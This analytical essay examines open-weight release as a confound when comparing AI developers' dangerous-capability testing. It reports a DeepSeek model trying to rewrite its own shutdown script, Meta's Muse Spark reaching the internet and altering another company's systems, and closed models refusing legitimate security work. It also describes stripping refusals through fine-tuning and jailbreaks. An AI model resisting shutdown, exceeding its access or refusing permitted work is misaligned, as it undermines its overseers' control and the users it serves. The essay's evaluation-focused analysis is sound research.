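# Open-weight release as a confound in comparing AI developers' dangerous-capability testing

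## The comparison and the objection to it

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer can run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model would give someone material help with severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and whether it could act outside human control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish long accounts of this testing with their main models, while some other developers publish a few paragraphs or nothing. Most of the work is voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements.

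If the law does not explain why some developers test and others apparently don't, something else must. A popular candidate is the AI safety community: the researchers, funders and non-profit groups whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some developers have close ties to these people and some have almost none. The inference at issue goes like this:

1. Developers with weak ties to the safety community show less dangerous-capability testing than developers with strong ties.
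2. Ties give the community a way to bring testing about. Employees who worry about severe risks propose tests and object when managers skip them, outside evaluators supply methods, and funders and advisers ask for results.
3. So the community's influence is what made the strong-tie developers test, and without it they would have tested about as little as the rest.

If step 3 is true, getting safety-minded people into a company is an effective way to get its models tested, and a developer such as Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, would test more if it hired some. If step 3 is false, the same effort might do more good if it went into legislation or persuading large customers to demand test results.

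The objection is that many of the weak-tie developers also publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can then download the model and use it without the developer's involvement. A developer that does this faces different questions about testing from one that keeps its model on its own servers, and those differences alone might explain a thin testing record. Rules can have the same effect. The US government's voluntary safety review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Two American developers equally willing to have their models examined could therefore have different records only because one of them publishes weights.

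### The terms

An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For example, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, since late October 2026. "Open-weight" is more accurate than "open source", which people often use for such models, because most developers withhold the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences.

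A **closed model** is one that people can use only through a service run by the developer or a partner. For example, customers use Alibaba's closed model Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's cloud interface or apps, while the weights stay with Alibaba. Bengio and colleagues describe several grades of access to closed models, from a chatbot with a fixed interface to services that let customers adapt the model to their needs.

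This kind of adapting is called **fine-tuning**, which means training a finished model further on additional data. A law firm can fine-tune a downloaded model on its own contracts to make it better at drafting them. Fine-tuning a model on examples of harmful requests followed by full answers teaches it to stop refusing. Developers of some closed models allow fine-tuning too (Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example), but customers have to send their training data through OpenAI's service, where OpenAI can inspect it.

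A **dangerous-capability test** measures whether a model can give material help with severe harm or could act outside human control. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* page collects its work on the subject, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Epoch gave the model some security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases. This result shows what the model can do, but it doesn't measure how often the model would refuse such a request from an ordinary user.

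A **safeguard** is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, mainly as a habit of refusing, and put others outside them. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and patching software flaws. The refusal rate measures a safeguard, while the index score measures an ability, so a reader who treats the refusal rate as evidence of ability may badly misjudge what the model could do if someone misused it.

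The service around the model adds other safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring of use, and account bans. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with the filters on. Someone who downloads a model gets the weights without the provider's filters, so the 40% figure is more relevant to them.

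**Safety-community ties** are a developer's links to people and groups focused on severe AI risk, through staff, founders, funders, advisers or evaluation contracts. Anthropic has almost all of these. Former OpenAI employees strongly interested in safety founded the company in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had paid for research on catastrophic risks for years, led its first large funding round. Signing a government code does not count as a tie. Bengio and colleagues list Mistral and Amazon among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, but a company can sign for legal or commercial reasons without having met anyone from the safety community.

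### What a developer can do after release

With a closed model, the developer keeps control after launch. Every request passes through servers that it or a partner runs, so it can watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts, add a filter, replace the model with a corrected version for all users at once, or withdraw it. Meta, for example, opened access to its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026. On 5 August it disclosed that during cybersecurity testing the model had got onto the internet, through a testing contractor's misconfiguration, and altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy uses the case to argue for testing open models as strictly as closed ones. The case also illustrates the developer's control, since Meta could still have changed or shut off the model for every customer almost four weeks after launch.

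Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot see how they use their copies, ban anyone from running one, or take them back. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual misusers, though a motivated person can usually find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. So a developer has to make any changes prompted by its own tests before it releases the weights.

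Some developers add a stage between closed and open release. Mistral first offered Mistral Large 4 as a preview, and Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that it planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights. The model was in effect closed for those weeks. DeepSeek, which runs a hosted service and also publishes weights, published rules on 3 December 2026 that require separate approvals for the two channels. Clearance for the hosted service does not automatically allow DeepSeek to release a model's weights. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest downloadable model of the time and with leading closed models.

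### Who releases what

Release patterns have shifted a lot, and a comparison based on reputations from 2024 would put several companies in the wrong group. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, now appears to release some models' weights and withhold others. Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had released that model's weights on 15 October, after extra safety training because the weights would be public, and said that the model met the release thresholds of its own risk framework. Three days earlier Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), citing Meta, describes as the more capable of the two. If that is correct, and Muse Spark Open is the most capable US open-weight model, as Meta's title claims, then Muse Wonder's weights are not public.

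Alibaba has moved in a similar direction. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 and then withheld those of its successor. According to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Alibaba still plans to release the weights of the smaller Qwen4 models.

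Some developers have also moved toward open release. The Chinese search company Baidu followed a closed strategy until it began opening some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its first with open weights since 2019. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, which Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes as the first open-weight model the company developed itself.

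In the table below, "open" developers publish the weights of their main models, "closed" developers publish none, and "mixed" developers publish some and withhold others. The entries for Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 follow Amazon (2026), which divided models into open and closed when it compared Ergo with its rivals.

| Developer | Release pattern | Newest main model | Ties |
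|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Closed | Claude Fable 5.2 | Strong |
| OpenAI (US) | Mixed: gpt-oss open, flagships closed | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | Strong |
| Google (US/UK) | Mixed: Gemma open, Gemini closed | Gemini 4 (closed) | Strong |
| xAI (US) | Mixed: some older Grok models open | Grok series (closed) | Moderate |
| Meta (US) | Mixed: Muse Spark Open is open | Muse Wonder (closed) | Weak to moderate |
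| Amazon (US) | Mixed: Ergo open, Nova models closed | Ergo (open) | Weak to moderate |
| Alibaba (China) | Mixed: many Qwen models open | Qwen4-Max (closed) | Weak |
| ByteDance (China) | Mixed: some smaller Seed models open | Doubao Seed series (closed) | Weak |
| Mistral (France) | Open | Mistral Large 4 | Weak |
| DeepSeek (China) | Open | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weak |
| Moonshot (China) | Open | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weak |
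| Zhipu, or Z.ai (China) | Open | GLM-5.3 | Weak |

The last column is a rough judgement from public links. OpenAI and Google rank as strong because both employ safety researchers from the community and have worked with its outside evaluators. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was an early donor to research on AI risk, and the company has taken advice from the head of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote a 2025 strategy paper on superintelligence with the same adviser. Amazon has a tie of sorts as a large investor in Anthropic, though a company's investments probably shape its testing less than the people it hires. The ratings of Chinese developers are the least certain. DeepSeek's new policy refers to red lines from a risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Chinese developers may well have other links to domestic safety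 researchers that are hard to see from abroad.

Even with a generous allowance for error in that column, weak ties and open release clearly overlap. The four developers with an open release pattern all have weak ties, and the three with strong ties all keep their best models closed. Comparing only those two groups therefore cannot show whether ties or release strategy accounts for a difference in testing. Release strategy could be a confounder, a separate cause that distorts the comparison, or a mediator, one of the routes by which ties have their effect. Alibaba and ByteDance are exceptions to the overlap, with weak ties but closed flagship models.

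### The objection's three parts

The claim that open release could by itself explain thin testing rests on three arguments:

1. Safeguards can be trained away: anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals, so testing the model with its refusals in place tells the developer little about the version that misusers will run.
2. Marginal-risk arguments dominate: a developer that judges its release by the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible may conclude that it adds very little, and that extensive tests would not change the decision.
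3. Others do the testing: once the weights are public, researchers, hosting companies and governments can run the tests themselves, so the developer's own record understates how much testing its model gets.

People in the debate over open models already use these arguments, mostly for other purposes. MacCarthy describes the first as a common argument against government review of open-weight models, and rejects it. The second draws heavily on a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on the societal impact of open models. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) summarises that paper as showing that text-based models raised the documented risks only very slightly. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is the sort of work the third argument refers to, since anyone can run such a test on GLM 5.3 without asking Zhipu for access.

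## What role release strategy plays

Suppose all three arguments are correct and publishing weights leads developers to test less. The safety community could still deserve credit for much of the testing at closed developers, if its influence is the reason they are closed. Anyone correcting the comparison for release strategy therefore needs a view on why developers opened or closed their models.

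An analyst can **adjust** for release strategy by comparing strong-tie and weak-tie developers on their closed releases alone, doing the same for their open releases, and averaging the two gaps. Adjusting can make the estimated effect of ties more or less accurate, depending on which of four roles release strategy plays.

### Four possible roles

Causal diagrams are a convenient way to distinguish the roles. An arrow from A to B means that A affects B.

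Release strategy is a **confounder** if it affects both ties and testing, which the diagram shows as an arrow from release strategy to each. For example, researchers who think it reckless to publish powerful models may refuse to work for a company that does so, leaving it with weak ties. If openness also leads the company to test less, weak ties and thin testing will occur together even if ties have no effect on testing. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook by Hernán and Robins (2020), gives the example of firefighters. Physically fit people are more likely to be active firefighters and less likely to die, so a simple comparison of death rates makes firefighting look healthier than it is. Comparing firefighters with equally fit people removes this distortion, and comparing developers within each release type would likewise remove the distortion from release strategy.

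Release strategy is a **mediator** if ties affect it and it in turn affects testing. For example, a company's safety researchers might persuade its managers to keep the weights private, and the company might then test more because it has a service to protect. Adjusting for release strategy is then a mistake if the aim is to estimate the total effect of ties on testing. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) write in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* that controlling for a mediator blocks "the very effect we want to estimate". Adjusting leaves only the direct effect, which is the difference ties make by routes other than release strategy, and there usually is one. A funder who hopes to place safety researchers at a company firmly committed to open release should care about the direct effect, while a funder dealing with a new company that hasn't yet chosen a release strategy should care about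 the total effect.

Release strategy is an **effect modifier** if ties affect testing more under one release model than under the other. The causal diagram then has arrows to testing from both ties and release strategy. For example, safety staff at a closed developer can keep asking for tests after launch, while their counterparts at an open developer have to persuade the company before it releases the weights. Hernán and Robins point out that such a diagram looks the same whether or not the effect differs between groups, so an analyst has to check by calculating the effect of ties separately for open and closed releases. They also warn that an apparent modifier may only be a stand-in for another factor. A heart transplant might save more lives where treatment costs more, but only because better hospitals charge more, so raising prices elsewhere would save nobody. Open release could likewise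 be a stand-in for a small testing budget.

Finally, ties and release strategy might have a **common cause**, such as the founders' beliefs or the business model. For example, a founder who expects AI to be dangerous may both hire safety researchers and keep the weights private. If beliefs affect testing only through release strategy, adjusting for release strategy works as well as it does when release strategy is a confounder. But beliefs probably also affect testing directly, since a worried founder would order tests regardless of who was on the staff. Adjusting for release strategy doesn't remove this direct effect, so the estimated effect of ties would still include testing that the founder would have ordered anyway.

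These roles can also combine in an especially awkward way. Suppose that ties push developers towards closed release, while commercial pressure pushes them towards open release and also leads them to rush their testing. A developer with strong ties that publishes weights anyway is then likely to be under unusually heavy commercial pressure. If an analyst looks only at open releases, the developers with strong ties will be unusually rushed, and ties will look less useful than they are. According to another textbook, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), adjusting for a mediator in such a situation can produce an apparent direct effect where none exists, and adjusting for anything that comes after the supposed cause is almost always a bad idea.

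### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, strong-tie developers make 80 closed and 20 open releases, and weak-tie developers make 20 closed and 80 open ones. The table gives three invented sets of testing rates, and its last two columns show the share of its 100 releases that each group tests.

| | Closed, strong ties | Closed, weak ties | Open, strong ties | Open, weak ties | All, strong ties | All, weak ties |
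|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Case B | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Case C | 90% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 76% | 26% |

In Case A, strong-tie developers test 64 of their closed releases and 6 of their open ones, or 70 in all. Weak-tie developers test 16 closed and 24 open releases, or 40 in all. The gap is 30 percentage points, even though the two groups test at identical rates within each release type. If release strategy is a confounder, ties have no effect on testing and the whole gap is misleading.

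In Case B, the gap is 50 points overall but 20 points within each release type. The other 30 points come from the different mix of releases. If weak-tie developers kept their testing rates for each release type but switched to 80 closed and 20 open releases, they would test 56 closed and 4 open ones, raising their overall rate from 30% to 60%. The effect of ties is 20 points if something unrelated to ties caused the difference in mix, and the full 50 if ties caused it. In the second case, adjusting for release strategy would remove 30 points of the effect. Likewise, ties would account for the entire 30-point gap in Case A if they had caused the difference in release mix there.

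Cases B and C have the same overall gap, 50 points, and the same average gap after adjustment, 20 points. In Case C, however, ties make a 40-point difference for closed releases and none for open ones, so release strategy is an effect modifier. Bringing safety researchers into a developer that always publishes its weights might therefore lead to 20 more tested models per 100 in Case B, but no more in Case C.

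Analysts can see Case C's pattern in the testing rates, but they can't tell from those rates whether release strategy is a confounder or a mediator, and more data would not help. Hernán and Robins explain that the same associations can fit several causal diagrams, so analysts have to use knowledge from outside the data to decide whether to adjust for a variable. For AI developers, that means looking at how they came to release their models the way they do.

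### Why some developers closed their models

Researchers used to publish weights routinely. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to OpenAI's GPT-1 in June 2018. The first question, then, is why some developers stopped.

At OpenAI, the idea goes back almost to the company's founding. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, emailed Elon Musk and others about an article on whether AI should be open, published on Slate Star Codex, a blog with many readers in the safety community. Sutskever repeated its argument that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI, which released the email during its legal dispute with Musk, quotes his conclusion that "it will make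 sense to start being less open" as the technology advances. Musk agreed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). The email is very direct evidence of the safety community's influence on release strategy. But Sutskever also treated openness as a business tool. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes him calling sharing everything the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes" in the same email.

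OpenAI acted on the idea in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, and published a much smaller version instead. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives concern about malicious uses as the reason. The company then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) says the stages were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as model sizes increased. The episode fits both arrows of the mediator diagram, because safety concern led OpenAI to withhold the weights, and withholding them allowed time for study before the next release.

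The GPT-2 episode explains less about later release decisions. RedMonk notes that OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after nine months but kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and argues that developers increasingly chose closed release because scarcity let them charge for access. OpenAI still gave principled reasons. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, reported that OpenAI had abandoned open release as "just not wise". By then OpenAI also had a large business to protect, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counted.

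Anthropic's case is similarly hard to interpret. RedMonk sees a clear commercial incentive for the company to oppose open weights, but also reports that Anthropic has consistently named the lack of guardrails as its main concern and seems to hold that view with deep conviction. The company's ties hardly came before its founders' concern about severe risks, and that concern could explain the ties, the closed models and the testing.

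Other companies, such as ByteDance, have kept models closed without visible pressure from the safety community. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, gave a financial reason for keeping models closed at the company's 2025 conference. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," RedMonk quotes him as saying. Amazon released Ergo's weights about a year later, with no obvious change in its ties to the safety community.

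Strong concern about safety doesn't always lead to closed release. In a reading list, Lambert recommends *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 essay by the American developer Thinking Machines Lab, as a clear account of how to balance publishing powerful models with taking safety seriously. If more safety-minded people come to share that view, a developer's ties to them will predict closed release less well.

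### Why other developers opened theirs

Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's reasons for releasing its models openly in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He wrote that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike closed developers, did not make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta's apps had depended on Apple's. He argued that open models should be safer because more people could examine them. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports doubters' view that Meta had come late to AI and hoped to disrupt the field by offering a powerful model for free.

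Zuckerberg's public letter was advocacy, and he had every reason to present a business decision as a principled one. It hardly matters here which account is right, because both explain the release mainly by Meta's commercial position. In neither account did Meta open its models because it lacked safety researchers to object. If the letter's safety argument was sincere, the belief that openness is safer may explain both the open release and the lack of such researchers, since someone who holds it has little reason to seek out people who believe the opposite.

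DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has put less weight on money. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". In his view, DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and it earned respect and gave its researchers a sense of accomplishment when others built on their work. He thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage, since OpenAI's had not stopped others from catching up, and he promised DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. ChinaTalk also observes that the company's mission statement mentions curiosity about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work) but not safety.

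DeepSeek could take this attitude in 2024 because High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid for everything. The company has since raised outside money and needs customers. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of leaked minutes from an investor meeting, finds that most of DeepSeek's revenue now comes from businesses, which apparently pay to use the models through its service even though they could download them for free. ChinaTalk adds that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in the four-hour meeting. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says that DeepSeek, unlike the research centre Bell Labs, has to support itself financially, though the publisher cautions that he has not confirmed the recording.

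The founder's silence about danger is weak evidence, since few founders would raise the subject while courting investors. But it is consistent with the 2024 interview, and together they suggest that the founder's view of AI explains both the open models and the lack of close ties. DeepSeek's new risk policy may be a sign that this view is changing.

The clearest evidence about motives comes from companies that switched to open release. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, in January 2025, and its success drew worldwide attention. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, ranked 19 Chinese developers that summer and reported that StepFun and MiniMax, which had both started with closed models, turned to open release after R1. Moonshot, which had kept its K1 and K1.5 models closed, did the same. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, but Interconnects gave no reason for the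 release and said it was unclear whether Baidu would continue.

DeepSeek's success seems to have led several other companies to change their release strategy within months. Nothing suggests that Moonshot, StepFun or MiniMax lost a group of safety researchers in early 2025, or that they had strong ties while their models were closed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives more likely reasons. The attention DeepSeek received showed Chinese start-ups that open release could help them attract investment and talent. They also had too few advanced chips to serve many users while training their next models, and open release eases that problem by letting customers run models on their own hardware. For Alibaba, open Qwen models might bring customers to its cloud business.

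The Chinese government also helps explain why companies there release weights. Webster argues that it could stop them, so its toleration of recent releases suggests that officials have not considered the risk unacceptable. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. RedMonk reports that state funds, including one worth $8 billion, help to subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. A company based in China therefore faces several pressures towards open release, and it is also far from the offices and social circles of a safety community centred on San Francisco and London. A developer's country is thus a plausible common cause of both open release and weak ties to that community.

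### Which developers fit which diagram

A causal diagram describes a group of developers as a whole, but a single developer's history can show which of the arrows applied to it. The table gives a rough indication of this.

| Developer | Main influences on release strategy | Best-fitting role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety concern at first, revenue increasingly | Mediator, in part |
| Anthropic | Founders' concern about severe risk, revenue | Common cause: founders' beliefs |
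| Meta | Advertising business, Zuckerberg's views | Common cause: business model and beliefs |
| DeepSeek | Liang's views on openness and AI | Common cause: founder's beliefs |
| Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax | Competition after R1, scarce chips | Common cause: country |
| Alibaba | Cloud business | Common cause: country and business model |
| Google, Amazon, ByteDance, Mistral, Zhipu, xAI | Mixed or poorly documented | Unclear |

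Release strategy would be a confounder in the narrow sense if it drove safety-minded people away or drew them in. This may well happen, but no company in the table is a good example. Moonshot had closed models for years, and that doesn't seem to have brought it closer to the safety community. An analyst also can't tell from developers' motives whether release strategy is an effect modifier. That would require testing records for open models from developers with strong ties to the community, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma.

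Competition may have prompted Moonshot to publish its weights, but the switches by Chinese developers don't rule out that an influential group of safety researchers could have talked it out of doing so. The closest thing to a test is how developers with strong ties to such researchers behaved in the same market. OpenAI released gpt-oss seven months after R1 but kept its flagship models closed. This is consistent with ties having a modest influence on release strategy, though OpenAI also had far more revenue to lose than Moonshot did.

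On this evidence, adjusting for release strategy is reasonable for most of the weak-tie developers, but it will remove some of the community's real influence at OpenAI and perhaps at Google. With Case B's testing rates, the effect of ties would probably be closer to the 20 points that remain after adjustment than to the full 50. It could be below 20, because a founder's beliefs and a company's country can affect testing regardless of how the company releases its models.

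## Which tests an open release calls for

The same test can be more useful for one kind of release than for the other. Suppose two developers report how often their models refuse harmful requests, one for a closed model and the other for an open-weight model. Customers of the first developer can only try to persuade the model to comply, while anyone who downloads the second model can train it to stop refusing. Giving both developers equal credit would therefore overrate the open developer's testing. But excusing open developers from all testing would be far too lenient, since some of them may never have checked whether their models can help someone build a weapon.

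### A common question for both release types

Developers of open-weight and closed models both need to know how much harm people could do with a model in the form they will get it. Different tests help to answer this because the forms differ.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan et al., 2026), summarised in Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, applies the principle that a requirement's burden should match what it achieves to AI testing. A required test has to be suitable, meaning that it gives meaningful information about the risk, and its burden includes computing costs, staff effort and disruption to the release. For this comparison, suitability implies that open release excuses a missing test only if publishing the weights makes the test uninformative, not if the test is merely expensive or awkward.

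Whether a test is informative depends on who will have the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four groups:

- ordinary users, who run the model as it is or with ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, who can modify it on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build software around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise and computing power are comparable to the original developer's.

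A closed developer can try to keep some of these people out, but an open release is available to all of them at once. An ordinary user can also download a copy that a professional team has already stripped of its safeguards. Tse and colleagues conclude that a given level of ability should trigger concern sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

The framework's conclusion is somewhat more credible because Zhipu, which produced it with the safety organisation Concordia AI, would have to meet the stricter standard itself. The collaboration also connects Zhipu to the safety community, so its ties there may no longer be quite as weak as those of the other open developers.

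### Capability without safeguards

A test without safeguards measures what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The developer can use a version that it never trained to refuse, often called a helpful-only model, or remove the refusals from the finished model. It then gives the model dangerous tasks, or harmless tasks that need the same skills, and scores the answers.

A determined misuser of an open-weight model will run something much closer to the version in this test than to the released version, so open release doesn't excuse skipping the test. Developers of closed models need it too, for three reasons given in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025): users find prompts that get past the refusals, customers can misuse fine-tuning services, and thieves might steal the weights.

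A developer should report how often the version of a model it tested refused requests, because each refusal counts as a failed task and makes the model look less capable than it is. Developers' labels for their tests can be misleading. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests of its Llama models as run "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Anthropic used the term "low-refusal" without saying how often its test versions refused.

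Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure how much the safeguards were hiding. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and published free software that tests a model, removes its safeguards and tests it again. Their estimate of "effective dangerous capabilities" multiplies two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

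Accuracy is the share of correct answers to nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge useful for attacks. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 openly harmful questions that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the score after removing the model's safeguards minus the score before.

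In an invented example, a small model answers 30% of the knowledge questions correctly and a large one 70%. Both comply with 10% of harmful requests before their refusals are removed and 90% afterwards. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a score that rises from 0.03 to 0.27 for the small model, a gap of 0.24, and from 0.07 to 0.63 for the large one, a gap of 0.56. Because the models have identical refusal rates, a developer that reported only those rates would miss this difference.

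Dombrowski and colleagues ran the comparison on two families of open-weight models: five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They found that the gap grew with model size, and that dangerous capability rose substantially once the safeguards were gone. A few dozen training examples were enough to remove them from the Llama models. In its summary of the project, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI is a little more cautious about the effect of size, writing that the gap "often" widens as models grow.

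The direction of this result is more trustworthy than any single score. A model that knew nothing and never refused would still score about 0.25 by guessing, because each question has four options. Answering exam questions is also much easier than guiding someone through an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a direct measure would need realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. They knew of no such test set, and publishing one could be a security risk.

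The models are also old. The software can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one powerful machine, while Mistral Large 4 has a trillion. A developer that can train a model that size can presumably afford to modify it for a test, but an outside researcher often can't.

### Capability after further training

Removing refusals makes a model willing to use the skills it already has, while further training can also add skills. For example, someone could collect material on a narrow area of biology, train a downloaded model on it and connect the model to a search engine. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer imitates this by training its own model in the dangerous skill and measuring how capable it becomes.

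Tse and colleagues regard tests that involve modifying the model as a necessary step before an open release. They argue that ordinary tests show only the least a misuser could get out of the model, while these tests give a better idea of the most. OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

A closed developer that offers no fine-tuning and protects its weights well needs the test less, because few outsiders will ever be able to retrain its model. Open release makes the test more important, so a developer can hardly cite open release as the reason for skipping it.

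The worst-case test is also the hardest to do well. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that people can modify a model in many ways besides fine-tuning it, such as merging it with another model or compressing it. Results also depend heavily on the training data and settings, and there are too many combinations to try them all. The researchers add that the field has no standard procedure. A developer that made one half-hearted attempt could truthfully report a worst-case test, so a fair comparison should account for how much effort each developer put in.

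### Capability with tools and agent software

Many dangerous tasks take more than a single answer. A person attacking a computer network tries something, looks at the result and tries again. Agent software lets a model work the same way, running commands and reading the output for hours. A test without such software may badly underestimate what the model can do.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test with agent software, covers ten models and 1,290 task phases, with up to five million tokens (short pieces of text) for each phase. The closed models ran in coding software from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the three open-weight models ran in a general-purpose agent program. This setup is realistic, but it makes the two groups harder to compare, because a model may do better in software designed for it.

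Open release doesn't excuse skipping these tests either, since a downloader can connect the model to any tools they like. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training or longer reasoning can lift a model well above its advertised performance. Better agent software will also appear after release. A closed developer can then test its model again and restrict it if necessary, while an open developer has to leave a margin for such improvements before release.

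Similar reasoning applies to tests of whether a model might act outside human control. Tse and colleagues left this risk out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But they gave no reason to think open release reduces it. A model's tendency to resist shutdown, for example, matters as much to someone running a downloaded copy as to a customer of the developer's service.

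### Refusals and resistance to manipulation

A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests. In *CyberDualEval*, five of the seven closed models refused every request to write attack code, including 157 requests for relatively low-risk demonstrations. Among the open-weight models, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten times, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five times and GLM 5.3 never.

The contrast is weak evidence of which models are more capable of an attack. Some of the closed models' refusals may also have come from filters in the service rather than from the weights. Among the five models that refused all the risky requests, the rate of correct compliance ranged from 37.6% to 72.4%, which suggests that some of them also refused a lot of legitimate security work.

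Once a model's weights are public, its refusal rate no longer describes the modified copies that misusers are likely to choose. *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of terrorist misuse from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on modified open-weight models. Such copies are easy to find. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards.

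Refusal tests still have some value for an open release, so open release only partly excuses a missing one. Many people use open-weight models unmodified through a hosting company, and a model that refuses reliably may deter someone who acts on impulse. The tests can also show when a model's refusals have weakened by accident. Further training on harmless data can cause this, so a law firm that fine-tuned a model on its contracts might make it less safe without noticing. FAR.AI's software tests for this by training the model on safe examples and then checking whether it has become more willing to answer harmful requests.

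Tests of resistance to manipulation usually use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. These tests are central for a closed model, because jailbreaks are one of the few ways to misuse it. Although there are easier ways to misuse an open-weight model, a company that builds a customer service chatbot on one still needs to know how easily customers could manipulate it, so open release is again only a partial excuse for skipping the tests.

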